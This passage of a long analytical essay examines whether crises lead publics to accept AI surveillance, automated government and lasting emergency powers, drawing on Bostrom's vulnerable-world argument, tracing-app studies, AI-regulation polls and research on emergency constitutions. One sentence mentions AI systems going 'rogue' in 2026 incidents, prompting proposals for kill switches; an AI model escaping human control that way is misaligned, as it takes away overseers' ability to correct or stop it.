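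Researchers would also need to compare the effect of a second shock with that of a first one of similar severity, which the London Bridge attacks don't allow. They would have to ask about perceived threat and trust in government separately. If people are growing used to danger, each shock should raise perceived threat less than the last, but if they blame the government, perceived threat should keep rising while trust falls. They would also have to ask who people want to hold the new powers, because support for emergency rule by the present government and support for an outsider can move in opposite directions.

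An experiment could test link 4 directly by describing a payment failure and a food shortage to all participants, telling only half of them that the first caused the second, and keeping the number of people harmed the same. Dombrowski's *Democracy Under Stress* already uses a laboratory experiment to vary how severe a crisis is and how strictly the government responds, and a similar design could add the second crisis.

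## Support for AI surveillance and automated decisions

Link 5 is the claim that a frightened public will accept or ask for AI surveillance and automated government, rather than more police officers, a new minister or a higher sea wall. Bostrom made the best-known case for the surveillance part of this claim, but his argument concerns disasters far worse than any that opinion researchers have studied.

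### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and some are gray, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

For his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if an atomic bomb could have been made from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. He argues from this example to universal monitoring in four steps.

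1. Someone invents a technology that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction with materials that anyone can get.
2. Some people would use it. He thinks more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people.
3. Only monitoring everyone would stop them.
4. After a few cities lay in ruins, most people would support such monitoring.

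The third step depends on milder measures failing. A government could keep the method secret only until someone leaked or rediscovered it. Confiscating glass, metal and batteries would be impractical because they are everywhere. The threat of harsh punishment would do little to deter people who don't care whether they survive. The government would therefore have to catch these people while they prepared, and since nobody knows in advance who they are, it would have to watch everyone.

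Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

He also describes a possible system for monitoring everyone, in which each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to AI software, which classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and cars.

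Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 a year per person. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 0.8 percent of world output after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries and 1.2 percent at market exchange rates. He thinks the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

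Bostrom suggests that a country might adopt the surveillance tag gradually, without any shock, because each new sensor was convenient, or that a danger might become so obvious that governments rushed to build the system. He expects that after easily made bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would back universal monitoring and even accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

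The software would have to be very accurate to stay within that ratio. With 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, a hundred innocent prisoners for each plotter would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people, or one in 10,000. If the system wrongly identified one person in 1,000, it would imprison about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. People who would accept the first ratio might well reject the second, and nobody would know the real ratio until the arrests had started.

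Nobody has measured public opinion after a disaster as large as the loss of several cities, and the evidence from smaller crises is mixed. Even after September 11, most Americans did not support wiretaps without a court order. Most Salvadorans approved of mass arrests that caught thousands of innocent people, but many of them could assume that the police were looking for somebody else. Nobody could assume that about a surveillance tag that everyone had to wear. Still, losing several cities would frighten people far more than either event did, and Bostrom is probably right that public opinion would shift a long way toward accepting surveillance.

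He is less sure about dangers without such proof, for which he says the will to act "may never materialize". His Cold War example suggests that even proof may not be enough to produce the measures that would remove a threat. Both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet they carried out only limited disarmament.

A monitoring system would take years to build, while a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction in an afternoon. To have the system ready in time, a government would have to start building it before the public demanded it. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and using little of its power, perhaps with technical limits on who can see what, but he concedes that this could make oppression more likely. Public demand would therefore have little to do with how surveillance began in the case where his argument for it is strongest.

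Bostrom doesn't judge whether universal monitoring would be a good idea overall. He says he left out most of the arguments against it because they are already well known, and that readers shouldn't infer that they are weak. His case covers only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, so it doesn't support a government using the tags to find tax cheats or protesters.

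### Replies to Bostrom

Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number of people who want to destroy civilization is not fixed. He names the effect after a young scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance makes a society more totalitarian, which radicalizes more people, which makes the society more vulnerable and seems to call for more surveillance.

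Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 8,000 plotters and monitoring stops 90 percent of them, so 800 get through. If monitoring also increased the number of plotters tenfold, to 80,000, then 8,000 would get through, as many as with no monitoring. Nobody knows whether the real effect is anywhere near that large, and Ćirković's main illustration of it is a work of fiction.

He suggests two other measures to add to Bostrom's proposals. Researchers could map which technologies are likely to lead to which others, so that they could foresee dangerous ones and avoid them. Governments could also do more to limit totalitarian movements and deradicalize people.

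Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating a risk as a threat. A threat is close, and people can see how it would hurt them, as when an enemy army gathers at the border. A risk is a possible future harm that may be distant and uncertain, such as the chance that someone will one day invent a terrible weapon. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the army withdraws, but measures against a risk have no natural end because someone could always invent such a weapon. Hobson and Corry, who credit Cremer and Kemp with raising this point about Bostrom's argument, also ask who would decide what counts as protecting humanity. They suspect that powerful states would answer in their own interest.

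In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) questions Bostrom's hypothesis by setting out an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that, even without more policing, people are extremely unlikely to find a technology that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable. Nielsen does not say which hypothesis is true, but he thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk depend on which one people assume. He adds that the danger depends on the condition of the world as well as on the laws of physics. For example, a virus that would kill millions in one population might do little harm in another whose immune systems could fight it. Better vaccines and air filters could therefore remove some dangers without surveillance. Bostrom also recommends some protective work of this kind, but expects it to cover only special cases.

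*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on how rapid AI progress could change society, notes that better surveillance could help authorities catch bioterrorists and groups plotting a coup. Whether surveillance prevented a coup would depend on who controlled it, since the people best placed to seize power often already work for the government.

Most of these writers ask whether universal monitoring is necessary or wise, not whether the public would want it. Better evidence on public opinion comes from the epidemic, when governments asked whole populations to carry tracking software.

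### What people did with tracing apps

COVID-19 tracing apps recorded which phones had been near each other, usually by Bluetooth, so that people could learn if they had been close to someone infected. They were simpler than AI surveillance because they applied fixed rules about distance and time and did not interpret behavior. In most democracies, people could refuse to use them. But they remain the largest real test of whether frightened people will adopt a tracking technology.

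Surveys taken before COVID-19 contact tracing apps came out suggested that most people would use them. Altmann, Milsom and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, surveyed people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, and about 75 percent said they would install such an app or keep it on their phones. In other surveys, few people were certain. *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing* reports that 49.7 percent of 1,003 people in France said they would use an app, but only 19 percent said "definitely". The review *Contact tracing apps for the COVID-19 pandemic* describes an American poll that split evenly, with 17 percent of respondents certain they would use one.

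Early use was closer to the firm answers, or below them. About 20 percent of Singapore's population downloaded its app, and 16 percent were actively using it when the review appeared. The French app had 1.9 million downloads in its first three weeks, equal to about 3 percent of the population. By then 460,000 people had removed it, and it had sent 14 warnings.

The gap between support for phone tracking and use of it was widest in Australia. Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, surveyed about 3,000 people in April 2020, before the government released its app, and about 1,200 afterwards. They found wide acceptance of tracking but much lower use. By early July, Australians had downloaded the app 6.5 million times, about half the government's target. By late August, the app had found only six people whom human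 tracers had missed.

Low use of a voluntary tracking app is weak evidence that people would resist a compulsory system. Each person has to find the app, install it and leave Bluetooth on, whereas phone companies can share location records without users doing anything. Garrett and colleagues described three tracking systems to different groups of Australians. People also widely accepted the one in which phone companies would give the government everyone's location, nobody could opt out, and the government could use the data to fine or arrest people who broke lockdown. In Singapore, the share of residents who had joined the contact-tracing program rose to nearly 80 percent by January 2021, after the government announced that people would need the app or a small token to enter many public places.

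The app in England and Wales shows the opposite gap, in which people kept using an app they no longer supported. Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, surveyed smartphone users eight times between October 2020 and December 2021. The share in groups that supported the app fell from 56 to 29 percent, while the share who had it installed stayed at around half over the first year. Support fell even though the app seems to have worked: the researchers cite an estimate that it prevented about 1 million cases and 10,000 deaths in its first year.

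Most of the fall came early, when support dropped from 56 to 40 percent between mid-October and mid-November 2020, just as England was entering its second national lockdown. Support recovered slightly over the winter, when cases were very high, and then declined again through 2021. It stayed at 29 percent in the last round of the survey, even though the Omicron variant had arrived and cases were near their highest level of the period. By then, though, vaccines had made the virus less deadly, so people had less reason to be afraid.

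Exley and colleagues found that people who worried less about the risk to the country were more likely to oppose the app, and that those who trusted the government to control the virus were more likely to support it. The study doesn't separate the effect of fading fear from that of fading trust. Installing or removing an app takes a small effort that many people don't make. Apps that stay on people's phones matter for the ratchet effect because a government can keep a tracking system running for some time after its supporters have become a minority.

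Evidence is mixed on whether fear itself makes people accept tracking. An experiment on worry by Alsan and colleagues increased requests for a link to an app. But a survey of 406 German adults, summarized in *Health Care Students' Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices*, found that app use was related to trust in the app's provider but not to fear of infection.

In two studies in Poland, Wnuk, Oleksy and Maison (2020), in *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies*, found that people who felt threatened, or who felt that they had lost control of their lives, were more willing to accept surveillance technology. Authoritarianism and attitudes to liberty predicted acceptance better than either feeling did. Threat was most strongly linked to acceptance among people who scored high on authoritarianism, as Feldman and Stenner's theory would predict.

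That finding seems to clash with the English one, in which high scorers took the epidemic less seriously. Both findings could be true if high scorers dislike lockdowns, which restrict them, but approve of tracking, which catches people who break the rules. If so, a crisis could lead people who care little about the danger itself to support surveillance. This explanation is a guess, since the English survey had no questions about tracking.

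### Facial recognition

Facial recognition requires even less cooperation from people than phone records do, because a camera can identify someone who doesn't carry a phone. In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 46 percent of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad, and 27 percent weren't sure. Support seems higher in Europe. In a 2024 survey by IE University in Spain, about three-quarters of Europeans supported police and military use of AI tools such as facial recognition for surveillance, though the two surveys' questions differ too much for a strict comparison.

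These surveys measured opinion in fairly ordinary times, so they can't show how much an attack would increase support. But if nearly half the public already approves and another quarter has no view, even the modest effects that Godefroidt found for terrorism could produce a clear majority after a bombing.

Politicians sometimes act before public opinion has time to shift. On August 1, 2024, three days after a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, and with riots spreading, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced plans that included wider police use of facial recognition. Police leaders had wanted the technology for years. The riots gave the government an occasion to expand its use, but the announcement came so quickly that the public is unlikely to have demanded it first.

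People may also accept surveillance because they think nobody can stop it. A citizens' panel in Britain discussed distributed acoustic sensing, which uses laser light in a fiber-optic cable to detect vibrations from traffic or footsteps. According to *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026), participants repeatedly mentioned Big Brother and Pandora's box. Some feared a new danger, while others, especially in London, thought the technology would add little to existing surveillance. Several spoke as if more surveillance was inevitable. Crime and surveillance provoked some of the strongest reactions, yet participants rarely chose them as research priorities.

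A single panel can't represent a country, but it shows how people can be both worried and passive. A Londoner who passively accepts one more sensor would probably tell a pollster that it was "acceptable". That answer would count as tolerance, and a politician could easily present it as support.

### Software in place of politicians

The public views AI surveillance differently from automated government decisions about people. In the 2024 IE University survey, 79 percent of Europeans supported using AI to improve services such as traffic management, but 64 percent opposed using it for sensitive decisions such as parole.

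The best-known evidence of wider support comes from a 2021 survey by the same university, which asked people in 11 countries about giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favor, with support reaching 66 percent in Spain and 59 percent in Italy. In China, 75 percent were in favor. The idea was opposed by 69 percent of Britons and 60 percent of Americans.

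The question combined a smaller parliament with a role for an algorithm, so Spaniards who thought the country had too many politicians could say yes without caring much about the algorithm. The university's 2019 survey had asked more directly whether AI should make important decisions about running the country, and only about a quarter of Europeans agreed. Because the wording changed, the higher figure in 2021 doesn't prove that the epidemic made algorithms more popular. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers, attributed the result to a decades-long decline in faith in democracy.

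Experiments comparing human and machine decisions suggest that people want a human in charge but don't mind software helping. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) compared decisions by elected politicians, by software alone, and by politicians using software. Participants considered software alone the least legitimate. They rated politicians who used software as highly as those who didn't on the fairness of the process and the quality of the result, but lower on how democratic the arrangement was.

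Support for automated decisions can also be fragile. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human. A benefits office that automates its decisions during a recession will make some visible mistakes, and each may reduce trust in the office more than the same mistake by a clerk would.

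Rule by experts resembles rule by software, since both replace elected politicians with a supposedly more competent authority. In a 2023 Pew survey of 24 countries, a median of 58 percent thought government by experts would be a good system, compared with 26 percent for a strong leader unchecked by parliament or courts.

Distrust of politicians explains part of this. Bertsou and Pastorella (2017), in *Technocratic attitudes*, found that Europeans with less trust in their political institutions were more likely to favor government by experts. A crisis can also increase this support. Amat, Arenas and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemics meet democracy*, found that it rose sharply in Spain as COVID-19 spread in March 2020. Experts look most useful in an epidemic, when doctors are on the news every evening explaining what to do. After a bank crash, voters may trust experts less because experts were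 running the banks.

Crises probably raise support for automated government mainly when they make politicians look incompetent while software still looks competent. Crises often make politicians look incompetent, but it is less certain that software would still look competent, and it would not if people blamed the crisis on AI.

### Control over AI or control by AI

A crisis caused by AI may lead people to demand limits on AI rather than its use in government. This is the main objection to link 5, and current public opinion gives it a good deal of support.

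Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Strong majorities in every country wanted regulation, and support was strongest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Hmm, to measure which kind of regulation people preferred, the researchers showed them pairs of imaginary proposals.

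Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave oversight to either governments or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first proposals, a gap about four times as large as the gaps on the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable. In China, it was not statistically significant.

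Support for regulating AI did not depend on political ideology or trust in government, whereas support for tracing apps did depend on trust. Demand for control over AI could therefore come partly from people who would never agree to more surveillance. But the survey didn't ask whether the police should use AI, and someone who wants strict safety rules for AI may also want cameras that can identify a robber. In the questions about policing, people preferred government oversight to self-regulation by firms, which would leave the state overseeing tools it uses itself.

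American opinion about AI hardened after AI systems went "rogue" in a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) reports that six in ten US adults now see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and that half want a pause in its development. Some lawmakers have proposed "kill switches" to shut AI systems down.

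A kill switch would control AI, but it could also centralize power. Klaassen and Frazier point out that the proposals don't make clear who would use the switch, what it would turn off or what would justify using it. If a president could shut down any AI system by declaring it dangerous, that power would extend to the systems that newspapers, hospitals and opposition parties rely on. Requiring a court to approve each shutdown within a few days would make the switch much less of a threat.

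In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could normalize state and federal officials' use of emergency powers before any emergency has happened. This is close to Hobson and Corry's objection to Bostrom, since an emergency based on a possible future harm has no obvious end.

The polls don't show that the public wants what Frazier fears. Someone who favors a pause may want Congress to pass one by an ordinary vote, as a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do. To find out how many people would accept emergency rule, a pollster would have to ask whether the president should be able to order a pause alone. Still, worried people who have never considered that question may not object if an official orders a pause without a vote.

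Whom people blame for an AI crisis probably matters more than AI's involvement in it. The table is an inference from earlier crises, in which people turned against whoever they held responsible. It does not report the results of a study.

| Whom people blame | What they may ask for | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or terrorists who used AI | Monitoring of anyone who could do the same | More AI surveillance |
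| The company that built the AI | Safety rules, inspections and fines | Little centralization if courts can review the regulator |
| The AI system itself | A pause or a kill switch | Less AI, but perhaps more executive power |
| A government that relied on faulty AI | Human decisions and a right of appeal | Less automated government |

The hackers the FBI described in December 2026 fit the top row because an angry public would have human culprits to pursue. After an attack that emptied the shops, people might want AI companies to check every customer's identity and report suspicious requests, and software would have to do most of the checking.

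Governments can also use AI to enforce controls on AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments could respond to the danger of misuse with intense surveillance and by keeping AI in the hands of a trusted few, and that this could become an overcorrection that leads to lasting totalitarian rule.

How much surveillance enforcement would need depends on the technology. If dangerous AI can run only in data centers that use as much electricity as a town, inspectors could monitor those buildings without monitoring the public. If it can run on an ordinary laptop, as many smaller downloaded models already do, a government would have to monitor what people do on their laptops to enforce a ban effectively. Laptops would then pose the same problem as the glass, metal and battery that are enough to make a nuclear weapon in Bostrom's example. The government might use AI to do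 this monitoring, even if the public had asked only for protection from AI.

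## How emergency powers are granted and why they last

A government needs legal authority to search laptops or post soldiers outside supermarkets. Nine in ten constitutions provide it through emergency powers, and governments use these powers often. According to *State of Emergency*, a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were under a state of emergency.

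### Scoring an emergency constitution

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, presents an index of how much freedom a constitution gives the executive in an emergency. The index averages six items, each scored from 0 (tight limits) to 1 (no effective limits). Three items measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare one, who must approve it, and which events count as grounds. The other three measure whether the executive can then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the media or take property without proper compensation.

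Kenya's 2010 constitution lets the president declare an emergency alone, but the emergency ends after 14 days unless the National Assembly votes to extend it. Emergency laws may limit most rights, but not freedom from torture and slavery, the right to a fair trial, or the right to have a court review a detention. The scores below come from applying the index's published coding rules to the constitution's text.

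| Item | Kenya's rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The president | 1 |
| Who approves | The National Assembly, after 14 days | 0 |
| Grounds | War, invasion, insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or other public emergency | 1 |
| Dissolving parliament | No such power | 0 |
| Suspending rights | Most rights, but not all | 0.67 |
| Censorship and seizure of property | Emergency laws can restrict the press | 0.5 |

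The scores add up to 3.17, and dividing by six gives 0.53. Bjørnskov and Voigt give 0.55, so they probably scored one item slightly differently. A different reading of the approval rule would matter much more. Scoring it mainly on the first 14 days, when the president needs nobody's approval, would change that item from 0 to 1 and raise Kenya's result to 0.69.

The index also leaves out some rules that may matter a great deal. Kenya's National Assembly, for example, needs a two-thirds majority to extend an emergency the first time and a three-quarters majority for each later extension, so a long emergency becomes harder to sustain. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has recommended this design, which he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator".

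Constitutions have generally given executives more emergency power over time. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2017. The share that name natural disasters as grounds for an emergency rose from 7 to 38 percent. Ghana's score for emergency powers rose from 0.14 under its 1957 constitution to 0.51 under its 1969 constitution, and Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Some limits have also become more common. In 2017, about 36 percent of constitutions limited how long an emergency could last and required the legislature to approve any extension, up from 19 percent in 1979.

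Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, so the text of a constitution is a poor guide to whether a country is free. A government can also ignore the text.

### When governments declare emergencies, and when they break the rules

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them unlawful, about one in seven. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or extended it past the constitution's time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

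The pandemic reversed that pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely among democracies, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. One possible reason is that democracies have more rules to break than dictatorships do, such as requirements to consult parliament, publish reasons and renew decrees every month. But the finding also means that a good record in normal times did not keep governments within the law when they were acting quickly.

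Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil if the country was also in an economic crisis. Among emergencies that responded to domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found unlawful ones more often in countries hit by recession. Riots during a recession are often a cascade, since the recession helps cause the riots. These findings give some support to link 4, but they concern what governments do when crises combine and don't show whether the public wanted it.

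*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries, found that governments were less likely to declare an emergency over terrorism in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike a declaration rather than demand one.

### Whether emergencies erode democracy

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It measured erosion with V-Dem, a database of ratings of countries' political institutions by more than 3,000 experts. Lührmann and Rooney's 2019 Good Authority article on an earlier version of the research, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, reports that the ratings showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or outright breakdown. They compared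 these cases with records of emergencies and accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

As with recessions, the increase multiplies a yearly risk that is small in most democracies. In an earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney put the increase at 59 percent, so the exact figure depends on choices in the analysis. They also found that when a serious decline coincided with an emergency, 86 percent of the democracies went on to collapse. That figure covers only democracies that were already in trouble. Most emergencies don't end in dictatorship. About half the world was under a state of emergency in May 2020, and no corresponding wave of new dictatorships followed.

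The main doubt about the 75 percent figure is whether emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, and democracy might have declined as much without one. An insurgency or attempted coup could also cause both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney partly concede this in the 2019 version, comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

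Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, offers a useful check. If emergency powers damaged democracy whatever the circumstances, emergencies over floods and earthquakes should do it too. Peltz examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while emergencies over domestic, man-made events were. Political conflict, or the intentions of leaders caught up in it, therefore seems to do much of the damage that a simple comparison would blame on the emergency. (Storms did lower the democracy scores of island countries, as we saw, but many of those were not consolidated democracies.)

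Another approach is to find something that affects a leader's emergency powers but is unrelated to that leader's ambitions. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* does this with data on 147 constitutions since 1816. It predicts the strength of a constitution's emergency powers from how specific the constitution is, on the reasoning that the drafters settled its wording before the current leader arrived. It finds that stronger powers give leaders an incentive to provoke international conflict. The method works only if a constitution's specificity has no other effect on conflict, which is hard to prove. But the result suggests that emergency powers change how leaders behave, and that some of the crises used to justify these powers would not have happened without them.

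Together, these studies suggest that emergencies speed up a decline more often than they start one. The 75 percent figure probably overstates the effect of the emergency itself.

### More powers, more deaths

People who agree to give up rights in a disaster usually expect this to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested that expectation by comparing death tolls from natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people affected, population, income and type of government. They included only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand.

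Disasters killed more people in countries where the emergency constitution gave the executive greater powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference, while the ease of declaring an emergency mattered little overall. In larger disasters, governments with greater powers also committed more violations of people's physical rights, such as torture and political imprisonment.

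The two economists checked for one kind of reverse causation, in which disaster-prone countries write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions, and found almost no relationship between disaster risk and the strength of those powers. A leader's eagerness to declare emergencies can't explain the result either, because the pattern was the same whether or not the government declared one.

That last finding also makes the result harder to interpret, because a power that a government never uses can't cause deaths. Countries whose laws give executives broad powers may simply have governments that neglect building codes or punish officials who report bad news, and those habits would kill people with or without an emergency. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that greater powers save lives, but only weak evidence that they cause deaths.

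### Whether leaders need the public at all

Rafael Trujillo took emergency powers in the Dominican Republic without waiting for the public to demand them. He commanded the army and became president in August 1930, after his gunmen frightened his rivals into withdrawing from the election. Less than three weeks later, a hurricane destroyed much of the capital, Santo Domingo. *State of Emergency* describes how Trujillo used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law. People left homeless may have welcomed the soldiers, but he would have had the army behind him without their support. He held power until he was assassinated in 1961.

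Turkey is a harder case because the government had public support. On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the army attempted a coup, and thousands of civilians went into the streets to stop it. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency five days later. His approval rating in polls by the Turkish firm MetroPOLL rose from about 47 percent in June to about 68 percent after the coup attempt, a large rally effect.

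The emergency lasted two years and reached far beyond the plotters. Good Authority reports that by 2019 the government had jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force and many opponents in prison, 51 percent of voters approved a new constitution that concentrated power in the presidency.

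Many people who backed Erdoğan against the coup attempt evidently did not back the constitution he put to a vote nine months later. It passed with barely half the vote, even by the official count, and should have won more easily if the public had rallied to him because it wanted permanent one-man rule. The government used the support it gained after the coup attempt to pass a change that many voters did not want.

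Erdoğan's party had also tightened its control over the media and the courts well before the coup attempt, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, which summarizes a study of five countries. The state of emergency sped up that process. The study covers only countries where democracy had declined, so it can show how leaders use emergencies but not how often emergencies lead to decline.

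Hungary is the most relevant example for cascading crises. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Viktor Orbán's government operated under one long emergency after another from 2015 onwards, first over migration, then over COVID-19 and then over the war in Ukraine. At times two were in force at once. The war emergency began in May 2022, a week before the pandemic emergency was due to expire. A government in this position can keep its emergency powers if a new crisis arrives before the old justification runs out, even if the third crisis frightens the public no more than the first.

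Leaders can obtain emergency powers with little public demand, but they need people not to resist. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 with hardly any public backing, and it collapsed overnight as crowds gathered outside parliament. Taking such powers is much easier for a president whom most voters admire, as in El Salvador.

### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew, the economist Robert Higgs gave the classic account of what happens to emergency powers after a crisis. He argues that a crisis leads people to demand that the government act, and the government takes on new powers. These powers shrink when the crisis ends, but not to their earlier level, so the next crisis begins from a higher one.

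American federal spending fits this only loosely. It was about 10 percent of the economy in 1940, above 40 percent in 1944 and back to about 11 percent in 1948. Higgs argued that spending is a poor measure because the lasting change is in the scope of the government's authority. The war's effect on that scope was clearer. The number of Americans paying income tax grew from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and in 1943 the government began collecting the tax directly from wages, as it still does.

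New agencies are one reason emergency powers last. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration to screen airline passengers, and a year later it created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed the new agency. Both have staff, contractors and budgets that depend on the danger continuing, and they employ the experts Congress consults about whether the danger remains. Their officials need not be dishonest, because someone who has spent ten years working on a threat will usually believe in it.

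Agencies are also reluctant to give up what they have already paid for. From 2015 to 2019 the National Security Agency (NSA) spent about $100 million on a program to obtain Americans' phone records. The program produced one significant investigation. The agency shut it down, but in August 2019 the administration asked Congress to make the legal authority for the program permanent, in case it became useful later.

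Governments can also use powers written for one crisis in another, without having to ask for new ones. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to stop commerce with Germany. In March 1933, when the country was at peace, Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same law to close every bank in the United States and stop a bank run.

Emergency measures also last partly because people get used to them. Americans began taking off their shoes at airport checkpoints after a man tried to blow up a plane with a shoe bomb in December 2001, and the government did not end the general requirement until July 2025. Few passengers in 2015 wanted the rule, but few wrote to Congress about it.

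A change of government may not end emergency powers. Good Authority points out that when a leader who abused them loses office, the successors have less reason to restore the old rules while they are trying to establish their own control. An opposition that promised to repeal a surveillance law may find the law useful once it takes office.

Officials also risk more blame for ending a power than for keeping it. If they let it lapse and an attack follows, everyone will know who was responsible, but if they keep a useless power, nobody will find out that it was useless. Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the NSA, expressed this attitude when an American surveillance law expired in June 2026. He said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a horrific risk, but that "it is irresponsible to accept any risk in this area", a standard under which no security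 power could end.

The public plays a small part in most of these mechanisms. Higgs thought crises also changed people's beliefs, leading them to expect more from government, which would link public demand to lasting power. The polls taken after September 11 fit this poorly, since the mood they recorded faded long before most of the powers did.

### How long a return to normal takes

The ratchet effect is a tendency that many emergencies don't show. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024) measured how quickly countries returned to their earlier levels of institutional quality and civil liberties after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share returned very rapidly, while others took a very long time or, in practice, never returned.

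Countries took longer to recover when their constitutions gave the executive more power during an emergency. This supports the idea that leaders prolong emergencies because they gain from them. But as with the disaster study, countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways that slow recovery.

Measures like these can also miss a ratchet, because a country's civil liberties rating summarizes many things at once and may hardly change if a single emergency power survives. A country could lift a curfew and reopen its courts but keep a database of everyone's phone calls, and still appear to have returned to normal. Tracking emergency powers individually shows more clearly which ones remain.

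### American surveillance since 2001

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA in October 2001 to intercept some Americans' international communications without court orders. The public learned of the program only in December 2005, from *The New York Times*. Fear after the attacks made Congress more willing to pass the Patriot Act, but the public could not have demanded the NSA program because it didn't know the program existed.

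Congress eventually made much of this kind of surveillance legal. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. The agencies also collect Americans' messages and calls with those foreigners, and the FBI has been able to search the results for Americans' names without a warrant.

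Section 702 came with a sunset clause, and Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that attempts at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties. The law expired on June 12, 2026.

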